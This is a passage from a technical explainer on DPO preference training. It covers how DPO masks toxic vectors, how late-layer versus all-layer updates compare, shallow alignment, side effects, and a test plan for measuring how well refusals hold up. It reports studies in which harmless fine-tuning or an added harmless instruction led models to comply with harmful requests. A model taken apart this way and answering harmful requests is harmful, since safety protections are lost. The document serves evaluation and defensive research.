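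Each feed-forward part adds a sum of stored vectors to the residual stream, weighted according to the input. Lee and colleagues found that some of these vectors promote insults and obscenities, and that DPO left them practically unchanged. DPO made many tiny changes in earlier blocks, which shifted the residual stream so that the toxic vectors got less weight. When the researchers edited only a few of the model's vectors to counteract this, the toxicity score went back up to 0.458. In Llama 2 7B, which they added in a later version of the paper, DPO instead turned the toxic vectors off through the gates in the feed-forward parts.

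Other researchers replied that this is only part of the explanation. Their workshop paper, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, attributes only 31.8% of the reduction to deactivated toxic neurons (a neuron here is one stored vector together with its weight). The full version gives even lower figures. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, took the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model and set their activations to the values they have after DPO. This reproduced the following shares of DPO's effect:

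| Model | Share of the toxicity reduction |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 23.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.5% |

The 31.8% comes from a different method, which adds up each neuron's contribution to a direction that represents toxicity, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Yang and colleagues attribute most of the reduction to small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. Nearly half of the neurons moved towards toxicity, but the rest outweighed them. The two groups disagree about how DPO suppresses toxicity, but both find that it suppresses toxicity rather than removing it, since the stored vectors hardly change.

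Both groups studied ordinary DPO, which updates every layer, so their results show that masking occurs but not whether late-layer training makes it worse. But some masking is unavoidable when lower layers are frozen. In GPT-2 medium, five of the most toxic vectors are in layers 12, 13, 16, 18 and 19, counting from 0. If only the last six of its 24 layers were trained, the vectors in layers 12, 13 and 16 would be activated exactly as strongly as before on the same text, and the trained layers could only counteract what those vectors add.

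It's unclear whether a late correction of this kind would be easier to undo than ordinary DPO. Lee and colleagues ask what would happen if only late layers were updated, but leave the question for future work. They suspect that the KL penalty spreads DPO's changes over the whole network. Jain and colleagues, in an earlier study without such a penalty, found that fine-tuning on synthetic tasks produced "wrappers", localized changes in the late layers.

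In practice, masking matters when the old behaviour returns after the model changes again. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, fine-tuned two chat models on harmless data and measured how often they then gave harmful answers to 330 harmful requests:

| Further training | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 1.8% |
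| Summarizing dialogues | 23.4% | 2.0% |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 2.8% |
| Grade-school maths | 3.3% | 2.9% |

The damage depended heavily on the model and the dataset. Llama's refusals would have seemed fairly stable in a test that used only the maths data, so a persistence test should use at least two harmless datasets.

On the same text, probes on the frozen layers give identical results before and after training, so they can't measure how much a late-layer run has masked. They can help explain a failure, though. If a probe separates forbidden orders from permitted ones in new wordings, the information was available and the trained blocks didn't use it. If it can't, the developer may need to train lower blocks or train the model to write out a check first, but this is less certain because the trained blocks may be able to use information that a linear probe can't read. The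 probe's position also matters. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's own assessment of safety is much easier to read at the template tokens that open the assistant's turn than at the last token of generated text.

### Side effects

The weights that change during preference training also affect behaviours that the preference pairs don't cover, and the loss doesn't penalize damage to those behaviours. With the added bottom block, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 82.2% to 72.7%. Its MMLU score fell by only one point, so a developer who relied on MMLU would have missed most of the damage. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same kind of update raised the maths score from 57.0% to 60.7%.

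A drop of 9.5 points on 1,319 problems is large, though Zhu and colleagues call the loss of reasoning ability slight. They don't report these tests for full DPO, so we can't tell whether the narrow update or the preference data caused the drop.

Side effects can also involve safety. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) reports that ordinary DPO made OLMo 2 7B comply with some harmful requests that it had previously refused, but only when the prompt also contained an extra instruction that was harmless in itself. The model still refused the requests without that instruction, so a test on plain harmful requests would have missed the change.

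The cause was in the preference data, where some pairs preferred an answer that complied with a harmful request over one that refused it. Goodfire ranked the 378,000 pairs by how closely they matched the unwanted change, removed the top 30,000 and trained again. Harmful answers fell by 63%, with no loss in maths, instruction following or the handling of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Twenty models had written the answers in the dataset, and removing the output of the worst four reduced the behaviour by 84%.

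This was again a full update, so it isn't evidence that late-layer training would do worse. Faulty pairs can teach a model the wrong behaviour whichever layers are trained. If an all-layer run has the same problem as the late-layer run, the developer should inspect the data before changing the window.

It's hard to write tests for side effects that nobody has thought of. Goodfire suggests collecting both models' answers to ordinary chat prompts and grouping the prompts by how the answers changed. On OLMo 2, this produced groups for formatting changes, wordier greetings and increased compliance with harmful requests. Reading a few hundred pairs of answers side by side is a good start, even without grouping them.

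### Shallow in layers and shallow in tokens

Qi and colleagues use "shallow alignment" for alignment that mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, and the term often has nothing to do with which layers are trained. They found that an unaligned Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when they started its answers with a stock refusal phrase. Changing the opening is therefore enough to make a model look safe, but the model has little protection once an answer gets past its opening.

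*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why training tends to stop there. Once an answer starts as a refusal, even the unaligned model gives a high probability to continuing it as one, so the later tokens produce little gradient. If a token has probability p, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to its own score is 1 − p. A first token with a probability of 0.1 has a gradient of 0.9, while a later one with a probability of 0.99 has a gradient of only 0.01. The paper proves a bound of this kind for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

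The proof assumes that later tokens are almost certain, but their measured probabilities in two Llama models levelled off at around 0.5. Later tokens should therefore give a weaker but not negligible signal. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives another reason: early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights behind them receive gradients from many terms of the loss.

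How far into an answer fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour can vary independently of which layers are trained. Late layers run at every token position, so updating only them can change a whole answer, while updating all layers may change little beyond the first sentence. The way training uses the data also affects how far the change extends. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with training in stages on three models. Staged training increased the average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 of unsafe answers from 3.3 to 9.0.

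A developer can measure how far into an answer the effect of fine-tuning extends, using numbers the DPO code already computes. For each run, the developer subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the policy's at each token of about 200 rejected answers, then averages the differences by token position instead of summing them over each answer. If the average returns to zero much earlier in the late-layer run than in the all-layer run, training only the late layers has also limited the effect to earlier tokens.

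### Does freezing protect existing skills?

Preference training can make a model worse at things it already did well, which researchers call the alignment tax. Indirect evidence suggests that freezing most of the network might reduce this loss.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, trained OpenLLaMA-3B, which has 26 layers, to get higher rewards. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse. The best remedy they found was to average the model's weights from before and after RLHF. They then averaged only one part of the model at a time:

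$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}}$$

When they did this only for layers 1 to 8 and kept the rest as trained, both the reward and the older skills improved. This suggests that some of the changes to the lower layers did more harm than good.

That differs from freezing those layers, because the upper layers had trained alongside changing lower ones and the average keeps part of the lower layers' changes. Lin and colleagues attribute the improvement to the mix of old and new features in the averaged layers, whereas a frozen layer has only old features. Their final method chooses a separate averaging ratio for each third of the model. On Zephyr-7B-β, it raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3% and the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9. Averaging needs no further training, so it is worth trying on an existing all-layer run before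 concluding that a late-layer run preserves skills better.

A model with frozen layers may also forget less simply because it learns less. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) trained different subsets of a model's weights on new facts. Models that learned more new facts forgot more old ones, whichever weights were trained. A late-layer run that gets 40% of the all-layer run's preference gain should therefore be compared with an early all-layer checkpoint with the same gain. Zhao and colleagues didn't match the gains, so the slightly better perplexity of their late-layer run is weak evidence that freezing protects skills.

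The output head may need more protection from forgetting than the blocks. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) found that forgetting during continued pretraining and fine-tuning was concentrated in the head's vectors for tokens that rarely appear in the new data. Adam can take large steps on these vectors even when their gradients are tiny. Raising the constant that limits such steps for the head alone removed 39 to 68% of the forgetting in seven stable settings. With LoRA, making the head trainable increased forgetting 23-fold. These results are another reason to keep the head frozen in a late-layer run, and to test the model on languages and symbols that the preference data lacks.

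### How many prompts detect a 5-point difference

Suppose the all-layer model handles 80% of reworded orders correctly and the late-layer model handles 75%. If each model gets its own random set of prompts, a test needs about 1,090 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Giving both models the same prompts takes far fewer, because only the prompts on which they differ matter. The approximate number is

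$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,(D - d^2)}{d^2}$$

where d is the difference to detect and D is the share of prompts that exactly one of the models handles correctly. If only the all-layer run succeeds on 10% of the prompts and only the late-layer run succeeds on 5%, then D = 0.15 and d = 0.05. The test needs 7.85 × 0.1475 / 0.0025, or about 460 prompts. If the models differ on 30% of the prompts, it needs about 930. A pilot with 100 prompts gives a rough estimate of D.

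With D at 0.15, a test with 120 prompts can reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more. Goodfire sampled 100 answers to each of 120 prompts, which measures each prompt's failure rate precisely but doesn't replace testing a wider range of prompts.

If a model gives no harmful answers on 300 prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. A developer may also want to know whether rewording the prompts hurts the late-layer run more than the all-layer run. This means comparing the drops in the two runs' scores rather than the scores themselves, which can take about twice as many prompts.

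### A test plan

The plan compares four models: the starting model, the late-layer run, the all-layer run and the matched control. All four get the same prompts, and the trained models need the same tuning and repeated seeds as the window search. Using 500 leaves a small margin over the 460 in the example.

| Test | What to run |
|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 500 requests in their trained form and in two new wordings, plus 500 harmless lookalikes |
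| Other languages | The same 500 requests in three languages, at least one of them absent from the preference data |
| Later turns | 500 conversations in which the request comes in the user's second or fourth message |
| Long contexts | 500 requests after 4,000 and after 16,000 tokens of unrelated text |
| Off-target skills | Complete test sets for maths, instruction following and needless refusals, with at least 500 items each |
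| Probes on the frozen layers | 1,000 labelled requests to train the probe and 500 in new wordings to test it |
| Persistence | The paraphrase test again, after training every model on the same two harmless datasets |

Whoever writes the paraphrases shouldn't have seen which wordings the model fails on. A fluent speaker should check a sample of the translations. If a judge model scores the answers, people should also score at least 100 of them. The probe's test set shouldn't contain rewordings of requests the probe was trained on, since it could then succeed by recognizing the topic.

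Running seven tests against each of two comparison runs gives 14 comparisons. If there were no real differences and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be about 51%. Any surprising result therefore needs a second test on new prompts.

The pattern of failures suggests what to change:

| Which runs fail | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Only the late-layer run | The depth of the update |
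| The late-layer run and the matched control | Too few trainable parameters, or poor settings for small updates |
| All three trained models, but not the starting model | The preference data or the loss |
| All four models | An old weakness that preference training didn't fix |
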